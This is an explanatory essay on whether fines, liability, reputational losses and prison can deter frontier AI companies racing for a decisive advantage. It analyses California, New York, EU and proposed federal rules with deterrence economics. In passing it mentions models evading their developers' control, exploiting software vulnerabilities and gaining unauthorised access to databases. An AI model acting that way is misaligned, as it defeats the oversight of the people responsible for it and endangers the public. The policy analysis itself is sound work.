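# Whether penalties can deter AI developers when winning the race promises decisive advantage

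## The race, the prize and the penalty

Several American states and some proposals in Congress rely on penalties to make the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence follow safety rules. One argument is that such penalties must fail. If the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system gains overwhelming wealth or power, then even a very large fine, which the company might escape, is negligible compared with what it could win. A company that reasons this way will break a safety rule whenever doing so noticeably improves its odds of finishing first.

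The argument combines an old rule from the economics of crime with a newer claim about what AI may make possible.

### Frontier developers and the rules they face

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for regulating such companies, defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from very broad data, and people can adapt it to many different tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The paper conceded that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

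Lawmakers have since settled on computing power as a stand-in. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A large frontier developer in California must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy to run the model elsewhere. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic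 risk from internal use of its frontier models, by default every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. It may not make materially false statements about any of this.

The companies write most of the substance of these frameworks themselves. Under this approach, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, developers design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have enacted laws on similar lines, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

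A licence differs from a penalty because the developer needs permission before it acts. Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing the release of frontier models, and potentially their development, as one option alongside a supervisor with the power to punish non-compliance. Congress now has proposals of both sorts, but none is law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, a form of "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards,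 though it too would let the government block dangerous models.

Something close to licensing already exists in practice. In 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, described how OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model as a limited preview at the government's request and released it broadly only after the Trump administration approved it.

A sanction, or penalty, is any burden that the law imposes for a violation. Fines are the most common kind. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, even when a company merely fails to follow its own framework. Another kind is the stop order. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the July version of a bill that she has since revised, under which the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of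 a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Wilfully violating an order would be a crime. Under a licensing regime, the regulator can also refuse or withdraw the licence.

A company in a race may care more about the delay from a stop order or a lost licence than about the money it would pay in a fine.

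### What the winner stands to gain

Transformative AI means AI that could change the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. The prize, V, is the extra value a developer gets from reaching it first rather than after someone else. V therefore excludes whatever the developer would earn by coming second.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, thinks it plausible that the first company to market with a highly advanced general-purpose model would gain a disproportionate share of customers, preferential access to capital and potentially even dominant geopolitical leverage. He argues that rewards this large discourage caution, because a company that moves computing power and money from capabilities to safety may lose ground to a rival that does not. No company can trust the others to hold back, so each has a reason to cut corners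 even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Researchers try to capture this pattern in formal race models. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that the technology would arrive whether he took part or not.

Some versions of the argument rest on power more than on money. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more specifically as having an effective countermeasure against every move opponents could make.

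Bostrom was writing about AI systems and the projects that build them, but more recent authors often apply the idea to countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several examples. In one, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress became very rapid, because those months might separate systems of roughly human ability from substantially superhuman ones.

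An economic advantage is weaker than a decisive one. A company could become the most profitable in history and still depend on courts to enforce its contracts and on a government to leave its data centres alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines the case for a national race to superintelligence, draws the same distinction for states. If transformative AI spread gradually through economies, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Even superintelligence would give a country that advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

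The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied this to companies in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times more productive. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets seized by force than to begin taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. But he agreed that a rapid jump in capabilities that surprised most of the world could produce a decisive strategic advantage.

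A court can still fine a winner that is only very rich, and the state can still collect, but a winner that can prevail over states will pay a fine only if it chooses to.

### Becker's rule

The argument depends on a rule from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), he assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, so the calculation can include a prison term as well as a fine. In Becker's account, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

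It follows that a rational offender is deterred only if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the authorities actually impose it. If F is the penalty, p the chance and G the expected gain, deterrence requires

p × F > G, or equivalently F > G / p.

In *No Soul to Damn* (1981), an article on the punishment of corporations, law professor John Coffee considers a company that expects to gain $1 million from a crime and faces a 25% risk of apprehension. The expected penalty equals the gain when the fine is $4 million, so the fine must be higher than that to deter the company. If the risk fell to 12.5%, the break-even fine would double to $8 million. The required fine can easily exceed what the company is able to pay, a problem Coffee named the deterrence trap.

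Doubling the chance of punishment raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the punishment does. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed that changing the probability affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment.

In an AI race, the gain from a violation is usually much less than the whole prize. A developer that skips a required safety test might have won anyway, or might still lose. Its expected gain from skipping the test is the value of the prize, V, multiplied by the resulting increase in its chance of finishing first, plus whatever it saves on the test. The argument against penalties therefore holds only if V is enormous and the violation improves the developer's chances by more than a trivial amount.

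### Why one violation may be enough

Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given that police, courts and prisons cost money. He modelled harm as increasing with the number of offences, which is reasonable for speeding or tax evasion. A penalty that deters nine out of ten drivers from speeding prevents most of the damage, and society can tolerate the rest.

It fits frontier AI less well, because a single violation might do most of the harm. SB 53 reflects this concern by defining catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful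 human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Singer and colleagues report that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

The losses could also far exceed the statutory threshold. Friedman cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage, and he suggests that misuse of an AI system could lead to something worse than either. No AI company is likely to have the money to cover damage on that scale. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a party with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Liability for the part it cannot pay does not deter it, and the victims bear that part of the loss.

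A developer that gambles on a violation would keep the prize if all went well, but people outside the company would bear most of the loss if it did not. Punishment afterwards could not reverse a catastrophe, so a penalty can protect the public from one only by deterring the violation. It has to deter every developer capable of causing the harm, including the one most willing to take risks.

### Four replies

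Those who think the law can still restrain developers have answered the argument in several ways. Some would punish executives and staff personally, because they could still go to prison even if their company won. Others would have the state stop violations before developers benefit from them, or reduce the advantage of finishing first. Another proposal is an agreement that binds rivals, so that a developer or country that obeys the rules does not fall behind one that ignores them. Some also deny that the winner takes all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competitors may catch up with the leader or steal its model weights, which makes a decisive lead less likely than advocates of racing generally believe.

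## The case that no penalty can outweigh the prize

Most of the premises of the argument against penalties come from writers who still want to use the law. Friedman describes how the race discourages caution, and Coffee describes the deterrence trap, though in the context of ordinary corporate crime. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts the point about incentives. In an essay of September 2026, he called for slower AI development and warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf (2026) agreed with him on this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race.

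Friedman, Coffee and Karpf do not conclude that penalties are useless. Friedman proposes a new form of liability, and Coffee recommends pursuing companies and individuals together. Karpf argues that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can threaten very large fines. The stronger conclusion also requires the premise that the prize is far larger than the gains from ordinary corporate crime.

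### When breaking a rule pays

A violation, such as releasing a model before completing the required safety tests, raises a developer's chance of finishing first by some amount Δ. If finishing first is worth V, the violation is worth Δ × V on average, ignoring the small saving on the tests. If Δ is 5 percentage points and V is $1 trillion, the violation is worth $50 billion.

The expected penalty depends on three quantities:

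- p, the chance that the authorities detect the violation and prove it;
- s, the chance that they can still collect the penalty once they have proved it;
- F, the size of the penalty, which cannot exceed the company's assets.

A developer that cares only about the average outcome will break the rule if

Δ × V > p × s × F.

This is Becker's rule with the probability of punishment split in two. In most corporate cases the split would add little, because a solvent company that loses in court usually pays. The split matters in a race because winning might change whether the state can make the company pay.

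Suppose for now that collection is certain, so s is 1. If detection is also certain, a $1 million fine deters only violations that raise the chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by less than one in a million. With a $30 trillion prize, the threshold falls to one in 30 million. No developer could estimate its chance of winning that precisely, and a shortcut that saved even a few days of work would probably raise that chance by more than either threshold.

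Detection is rarely certain. If the probability of detection (p) is 25%, the fine has to be four times the expected gain to offset it. The table gives the fine at which a developer would break even.

| Rise in the chance of winning | Fine needed if V is $1 trillion | Fine needed if V is $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $4 billion | $120 billion |
| 1 point | $40 billion | $1.2 trillion |
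| 5 points | $200 billion | $6 trillion |

Better enforcement lowers these figures only to a limit, because p cannot exceed one. Even if inspectors caught every violation, the fine for a 5-point gain would still have to be $50 billion for the smaller prize and $1.5 trillion for the larger.

These results depend on Δ, and the values here are only illustrations. Δ may be close to zero for some violations. For example, a developer that reports a safety incident a week late gains little or nothing in the race, so a modest fine could be enough to make it report on time. The argument is strongest for rules that take up a developer's time or computing power, such as a duty to hold back a model until it passes a test.

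### Detection and proof

Coffee thought that companies could easily conceal most of their crimes because the victims often did not know they had been harmed. Price-fixing was an exception because it involves several companies and many employees, and the conspirators have to either recruit any new competitor or drive it out. A safety violation inside one company has fewer witnesses. It also involves judgement, so the people responsible may convince themselves that it is legal. Prosecutors may struggle to prove intent where the offence requires it.

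A breach of a frontier AI framework has several of these features. A developer that tests a model less thoroughly than it promised may not injure anyone for a long time. The developer also wrote the promise itself and can word the next one more loosely. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law also excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

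Other provisions make detection more likely. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a yearly audit by an outside party with no financial interest in the developer. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could inspect their unredacted records at any time.

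The 25% in the calculations is an illustrative figure from one of Coffee's examples. He noted that nobody could estimate even roughly how often white-collar crime led to a conviction. That uncertainty has a limited effect on the argument, because raising the chance of detection from 25% to certainty divides the necessary fine by four, while raising the prize from $1 trillion to $30 trillion multiplies it by thirty.

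### The fines in current laws and bills

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation does not rise with the size of the company. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones have some duties under the same law.

Published summaries disagree about the maximum penalty. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* puts it at up to $10 million for repeated violations, but that figure does not appear in the enacted statute. It may come from an earlier version of the bill, since a California State Assembly analysis lists a reduction from $10 million among the amendments.

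New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar history. Its fines were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the amounts still given in older summaries. Legislators cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction, according to Gluck in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. A large developer that operates a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement owes a further $1,000 a day. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

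An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have tied fines to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, describes penalties of up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

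Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Of the federal bills pending in late 2026, the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed penalties. According to a summary of the July version from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill would cap penalties per violation per day at $1 million for most duties and $10 million for breach of an emergency order. The SAFE AI Act would control releases, as the MONITOR Act would, and would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as Hashim and colleagues explain.

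| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main penalties for companies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; injunctions |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
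| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Up to 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Pending, since revised | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breach of an emergency order; criminal penalties if wilful |
| MONITOR Act | Pending | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Block on release; liability to third parties |

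The daily fines in the FRONTIER Act are much heavier than they first appear. A single violation lasting a year could cost a developer $365 million. That is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company just above the threshold for the bill's top tier, which is $5 billion in revenue over three years. Defying an emergency order for 90 days could cost $900 million.

Even a $900 million penalty is small beside the prize. If punishment were certain and V were $1 trillion, that penalty would deter only violations that added less than 0.09 percentage points to the chance of winning. A company would need annual revenue of about $6.7 trillion for the EU's 3% fine to reach the $200 billion in the earlier example. SB 1047's higher rate would have reached that sum only for a model that cost about $670 billion to train.

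### What the prize might be worth

The $30 trillion figure corresponds to the "total addressable market" that, Karpf reports, Anthropic was promoting while it prepared to sell shares to the public. A total addressable market is the revenue available if every potential customer bought the product. The sum is close to the annual output of the United States economy. It is a poor estimate of V because it ignores costs and includes sales that would go to competitors or that the company would make even if it came second.

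Share prices give a more conservative estimate. By October 2025, a sale of employee shares had valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Such a valuation averages the company's worth if it wins and its worth if it does not, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose investors gave such a company a 25% chance of finishing first and thought it would be worth $200 billion otherwise. To average $500 billion, it would have to be worth $1.4 trillion if it won, which makes V $1.2 trillion. If they gave it an even chance, V would be $600 billion.

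These probabilities are guesses, but they suggest that $1 trillion is a reasonable figure for a commercial prize. A $30 trillion prize would require more, such as an AI system that takes over much of the work in the economy while one company keeps most of the profit.

Neither measure includes the value of power. Investors pay for expected profits, and no market sets a price on a decisive strategic advantage. A founder who cares about controlling the technology, or about keeping it from a rival, may also value winning more than the shareholders do.

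Current profits are tiny compared with the prize. According to Karpf, Anthropic had recently been profitable for two consecutive quarters. A company in that position would have to pay a very large fine out of its investors' money or out of the future profits that made the violation attractive.

### Fines that exceed what a company owns

Coffee's deterrence trap arises because a company cannot pay a fine larger than its wealth. He considered a company with $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If its chance of being caught were 8%, a fine would have to reach $12.5 million to cancel the gain, which is more than the company has. Below a 10% chance of detection, no fine would deter it. Raising the legal maximum would not help, because a small company that cannot afford a $500,000 fine is no more threatened by one of $5 million.

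An AI developer worth $500 billion that can gain $50 billion from a violation also has assets ten times the gain, so the fine needed to deter it again exceeds its value if the detection rate is below 10%. At a 25% detection rate, the necessary fine is $200 billion, which is less than the company's value. With a $1 trillion prize, then, the law could in principle deter the violation, although no current statute comes close to authorising such a fine. With a $30 trillion prize, the fine at the same detection rate would have to be $6 trillion, or twelve times what the company is worth.

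The largest fine a developer can actually pay is lower than its valuation, because it cannot pay a court with expected future profits unless someone will lend against them or buy its shares. Coffee doubted that banks would lend much to a recently convicted company, particularly if further lawsuits were likely. Instalments would not solve the problem either, since a delayed fine costs the company less unless the court adds heavy interest.

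To get round the shortage of cash, he considered what he called an "equity fine", in which the company would issue new shares to a public fund instead of paying money. Applied to an AI developer, this penalty would have an unusual advantage, because the shares would give the public a claim on the prize itself. But the shares would still be worth no more than the company, and the fund would depend on the winner continuing to honour its shareholders' rights.

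Judges may also refuse to impose the largest fines a company could pay, because the cost of a severe fine passes through the company to people who did nothing wrong, such as ordinary shareholders. Coffee called this problem "overspill" and expected courts to respond by imposing less than the law allowed. Managers also have less reason to look hard for violations by their own staff if the state cannot penalise the company adequately.

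### A winner that does not have to pay

The calculations so far assume that the state can collect whatever a court orders. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay, and the state would then be able to penalize only companies that broke the rules and lost the race anyway.

Suppose a violation would raise a developer's chance of winning a $1 trillion prize from 40% to 45%, with a 25% chance of detection. The fine needed to deter it would be $200 billion if the developer would pay whether it won or lost. If it would pay only after losing, which has a 55% chance, the fine would have to be about $364 billion. For a developer whose violation would raise its chance of winning from 85% to 90%, the chance of losing is only 10%, and the fine would have to be $2 trillion. The developers closest to winning would therefore be the hardest to deter, and they are likely to have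 the most capable systems.

A state might also decline to collect a penalty from a winner it could still control. Friedman thinks bankrupting a frontier developer could be counterproductive, even after a catastrophe, if that developer were unusually well placed to prevent further harm. Its staff and technology might pass to a less scrupulous company or to a foreign competitor. A government that relied on the winner's systems for defence would have a similar reason to settle for less. A developer that expects this leniency will treat s as lower than the state's legal powers suggest.

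If the winner is only very rich, a court can take a sum that grows with the prize. Suppose the law made a developer that won after breaking the rules forfeit the whole of V. Suppose also that the violation raises its chance of winning from 25% to 30%, again with a 25% chance of detection. The expected forfeiture is 25% of 30% of V, or 7.5% of the prize, while the expected gain from the violation is only 5%. The developer is better off obeying, whether V is $1 trillion or $30 trillion, because the expected forfeiture and the expected gain both grow in proportion to V.

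The prize is therefore large enough to outweigh fixed fines, and fines tied to computing costs or to a small share of one year's revenue, which covers every fine in the table above. Its size alone does not prove that confiscating the prize itself would fail to deter developers. That would also require detection to be unlikely, or the winner to be able to keep what it has won.

### A company that is about to lose

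A developer falling behind has a different reason to ignore a fine. It may have raised a lot of money on the promise of winning, and expect to have spent most of it by the time a rival finishes. A penalty would then take assets the company already expects to lose.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of winning a $1 trillion prize and would have only $5 billion left if it lost. A violation that doubled its chance to 2% would be worth $10 billion on average. Even if the state were certain to detect the violation and could collect from winners and losers alike, a $200 billion fine would not outweigh that gain. The developer would pay the full fine only if it won, at an average cost of $4 billion across all outcomes. If it lost, it would pay its remaining $5 billion, which adds an average of $4.9 billion. The expected penalty is therefore $8.9 billion, which is less than the $10 billion the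 developer expects to gain.

The owners of a nearly insolvent bank may favour a reckless loan because they keep the profit if it succeeds, while depositors or the state absorb much of the loss if it fails. Banking economists call this "gambling for resurrection".

Fines should have more effect on a company with valuable businesses that it would keep even if it lost the race. Google, for example, earns most of its money from products that existed before the current race. Such a company has more for the state to seize and may have less to gain from finishing first. But if it believes a rival's victory would destroy those businesses, fines lose this extra effect, because the difference between winning and losing is then much larger.

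### Liability for harm

The penalties discussed so far punish a company for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone is harmed. Liability law makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Legislators then don't have to write a detailed safety rule, but the company still can't pay more than it owns.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his model, a party decides how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. A party that would have to pay for the whole loss chooses the level of care that is best for society, because it weighs the cost of care against the whole expected loss. If its assets are smaller than the loss, it considers only what it could be made to pay, so it spends too little.

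Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model will cause $16 trillion in damage, the estimated cost to the United States of the coronavirus pandemic. Removing that risk would be worth up to $160 billion to the public. It would be worth no more than $5 billion to a developer with $500 billion in assets, because the developer faces at most a 1% chance of losing everything it owns.

Shavell found that a negligence rule reduces the problem. Under such a rule, a party that takes the care the law requires owes nothing if an accident follows, so taking that care may be worthwhile even for a party that could not pay for the whole loss. He also found that judgment-proof parties have too little reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses they would otherwise leave to the victims.

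Friedman's proposal, "shared residual liability", is meant to extend the limit by making the other frontier developers together pay whatever the responsible company could not. A formula would set each developer's share based on its risk, using measures such as computing power and AI revenue. Victims would recover more, and each company would have a financial reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them.

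The plan does less to deter a developer that is determined to win, because that developer would still lose no more than its own assets. The extra deterrence has to come from pressure by competitors, who may not know what the developer is doing. Friedman also acknowledges that the plan would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable. Even the industry's combined assets might not cover a loss of $16 trillion.

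### Customers and reputation

A company that breaks a safety rule risks a fine, but it may also lose customers and investors, and its best researchers may go to a competitor. These losses do not depend on a court's ability to collect, and they can occur long before a trial ends.

Reputational penalties are probably too small to change the result if they are only a loss of business. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose a tenth of it each year for five years, or $10 billion in total, if the public learned of a violation. With a 25% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, against an expected gain of $50 billion. Coffee also thought that the stigma of a conviction mattered less to a corporation than to an individual.

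The objection is much stronger if a scandal would make the developer less likely to win. Customers and investors pay for the computing power that keeps it in the race, so losing them could cost it part of its lead. Write δ for the fall in its chance of winning if someone exposes the violation. When the prize is so large that money fines hardly matter, the developer will break the rule only if

Δ > p × δ.

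V cancels out because it now appears on both sides. A violation that adds 5 points and has a 25% chance of exposure is not worth committing if the developer would lose more than 20 points when exposed. If the chance of exposure were 80%, a loss of just over 6 points would be enough to deter it. A stop order can have the same effect, since it also takes away time the developer needs.

Whether the threat of a damaged reputation can deter a developer depends on its customers. Some may leave a developer that deceived them about safety, while others will stay with whichever company has the most capable model. A violation during training or internal use may also remain secret until the race is over, when the winner's customers might have nowhere else to go.

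### Violations that might be worth allowing

Becker did not aim to prevent every offence, and economists who follow him usually base the ideal fine on the harm done. An offender who gains more than the harm will then pay the fine and go ahead, and society as a whole is better off. If being first to transformative AI is worth trillions, some violations of safety rules may also bring gains greater than the harm they do.

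With the smaller prize, a violation's expected harm exceeds the developer's gain. A 1% chance of a $16 trillion loss is $160 billion of expected harm, more than three times the $50 billion gain. At a 25% chance of detection, the fine based on harm would be $640 billion, which the developer would be even less able to pay. With a $30 trillion prize, the $1.5 trillion gain does exceed the expected harm, so the objection needs a different answer.

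V measures the developer's gain, much of which may come at the expense of rivals. If a competitor would have released a similar system three months later, the violation gives the public the technology three months earlier, while the winner may gain a dominant position that lasts for years. A harm-based fine would lead to the right decision only if the developer's private gain were also a gain to society.

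The harm could also be far greater than that of a pandemic. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. Commercial gains could not compensate the people killed in such an event.

Legislators can write a comparison of benefits and risks into the rule. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that fell short would, by definition, be running a risk that the benefits did not justify. The objection is stronger against rules that prevent little harm, such as a filing requirement that delays a useful model without making it safer.

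## Punishing executives and staff instead of companies

A fine can take no more than a company owns, and a company cannot go to prison. Coffee took the title of his article from Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, who complained that a corporation had "no body to be kicked". Coffee thought limited wealth was no serious obstacle to deterring individuals, such as executives, because the state can threaten them with prison when a fine would exceed what they have.

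The size of the prize also matters less to a person facing prison than to a company facing a fine. To a company's shareholders, a prize of $30 trillion is worth thirty times as much as a prize of $1 trillion, but few people value their own money that way. A second billion dollars changes a person's life much less than the first, while a ten-year sentence takes as many years from a billionaire as from anyone else. Most of the people needed to carry out a violation would also receive only a tiny part of the prize.

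### What each person stands to gain

In the earlier examples, the violation raised a developer's chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by 5 percentage points, so the violation was worth $50 billion on average. The table divides that gain among people according to the shares they hold.

| Person | Share of the company | Extra wealth if the company wins | Average gain from the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
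| Founder | 10% | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Executive | 1% | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Employee | 0.001% | $10 million | $500,000 |

The employee's expected gain of $500,000 is a 5% chance of $10 million. If the violation also brings a 25% chance of prison, the employee is five times as likely to be imprisoned for it as to get rich from it.

The same comparison applies to everyone in the table. Let W be the value a person places on the company's victory, D the loss they would suffer from the prison sentence, and q the chance that they actually serve it. They will take part only if

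Δ × W > q × D, or equivalently W / D > q / Δ.

With Δ at 5% and q at 25%, W has to be more than five times D. Few employees would value $10 million that highly. $10 billion might tempt some executives, though probably not many. A founder who owns 10% of a company worth $500 billion already has $50 billion on paper, and another $100 billion would buy little that the $50 billion could not. If money were the only motive, the threat of prison could deter even the founder.

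A larger prize weakens this result only slowly. If the prize were $30 trillion, the employee would receive $300 million, but would probably not value that thirty times as much as $10 million.

A low chance of conviction weakens deterrence more. If q were 5%, a person would go ahead whenever W exceeded D. At 1%, victory would only have to be worth more than a fifth of the loss from prison. Rates this low are plausible. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies are ever detected. Prosecutors must then identify the person responsible and persuade a jury. If they succeeded in 15% of the detected cases, q would be 5%.

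### Prosecuting the company and the individual together

Coffee thought the case for prosecuting executives was strong, but he did not want prosecutors to ignore the company. The same evidence can convict both, often at the same trial. Plea bargaining also gives every defendant a reason to implicate the others for a lighter sentence. In one case he cites, the former general counsel of the conglomerate Gulf and Western pleaded guilty and received probation in exchange for testifying against the company.

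A company can also offer to plead guilty to protect individuals from prosecution. Coffee mentions a tentative deal in which prosecutors would have dropped the charges against individuals in exchange for the company's guilty plea, though the company's founder rejected it. An AI developer close to a trillion-dollar prize would have good reason to accept such a deal, because a fine would cost it little, but it might lose the race without its leaders. Prosecutors would have to refuse the deal if they wanted to deter the next developer.

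American policy has often favoured pursuing individuals. Under the Justice Department's "Yates Memo" of 2015, a company received credit for cooperating only if it disclosed all individual misconduct. As Admati and colleagues describe, the department has since become more lenient towards companies. In May 2025 the head of its Criminal Division promised not to charge companies that report themselves, cooperate fully and repair the damage. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan have offered similar terms even when senior leaders took part in the misconduct. Admati and colleagues find that penalty reductions this large can increase total harm, because they make misconduct more profitable in the period before the company reports it. In an AI race, a company might need only that period to win.

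In 1993, Shavell and a fellow economist, Mitchell Polinsky, published *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* A company that must pay for the harm its staff cause will discipline careless employees itself. But it can do little more than dismiss them and withhold pay, which may be too weak a deterrent when the potential harm is large. Public fines or prison can then add deterrence that the company cannot. Dismissal deters even less when offenders can easily find other work, as research cited by Admati and colleagues found for financial advisers. Experienced AI researchers could probably find other work easily too.

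Polinsky and Shavell considered a company that wants its employees to be careful. A developer that expects to gain $50 billion from a violation wants its employees to go along with it, and may dismiss those who object. The threat of prison must then be stronger than in their analysis, because it has to outweigh the company's rewards and pressure. But the state can no longer rely on the company to discipline its employees, which removes the main reason for leaving their punishment to the company.

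### Whether staff could stop a founder

A founder cannot break a testing rule alone. Engineers have to train the model, someone has to approve its release, and the people who would have run the tests would know they were skipped. If a violation needed the help of twenty people, and each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would agree would be 12%. Even those who agreed might later report the violation. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 64%.

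These figures are optimistic because a founder can choose loyal people and replace those who refuse, and because colleagues influence one another. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within days. Nobody was asking them to commit a crime, but the episode showed how firmly a workforce can support its leader.

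Staff have sometimes made their company drop a project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. But the contract was not essential to Google, and other contractors carried on the work. A founder who thinks the whole company depends on a project would resist staff pressure much harder.

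A criminal law might make it easier for employees who already have doubts to refuse work. They could tell a manager that the work was illegal, which is easier than defending a personal view of the risks. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), several current employees of AI companies endorsed a proposed ban on superintelligence. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the industry's current course.

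Automation could weaken this check, because the more of the research AI systems do, the fewer people a founder has to persuade. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. According to the magazine Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's use in research and development.

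### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence in the United States. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill covers systems that outperform human cognition in most domains or tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

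The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

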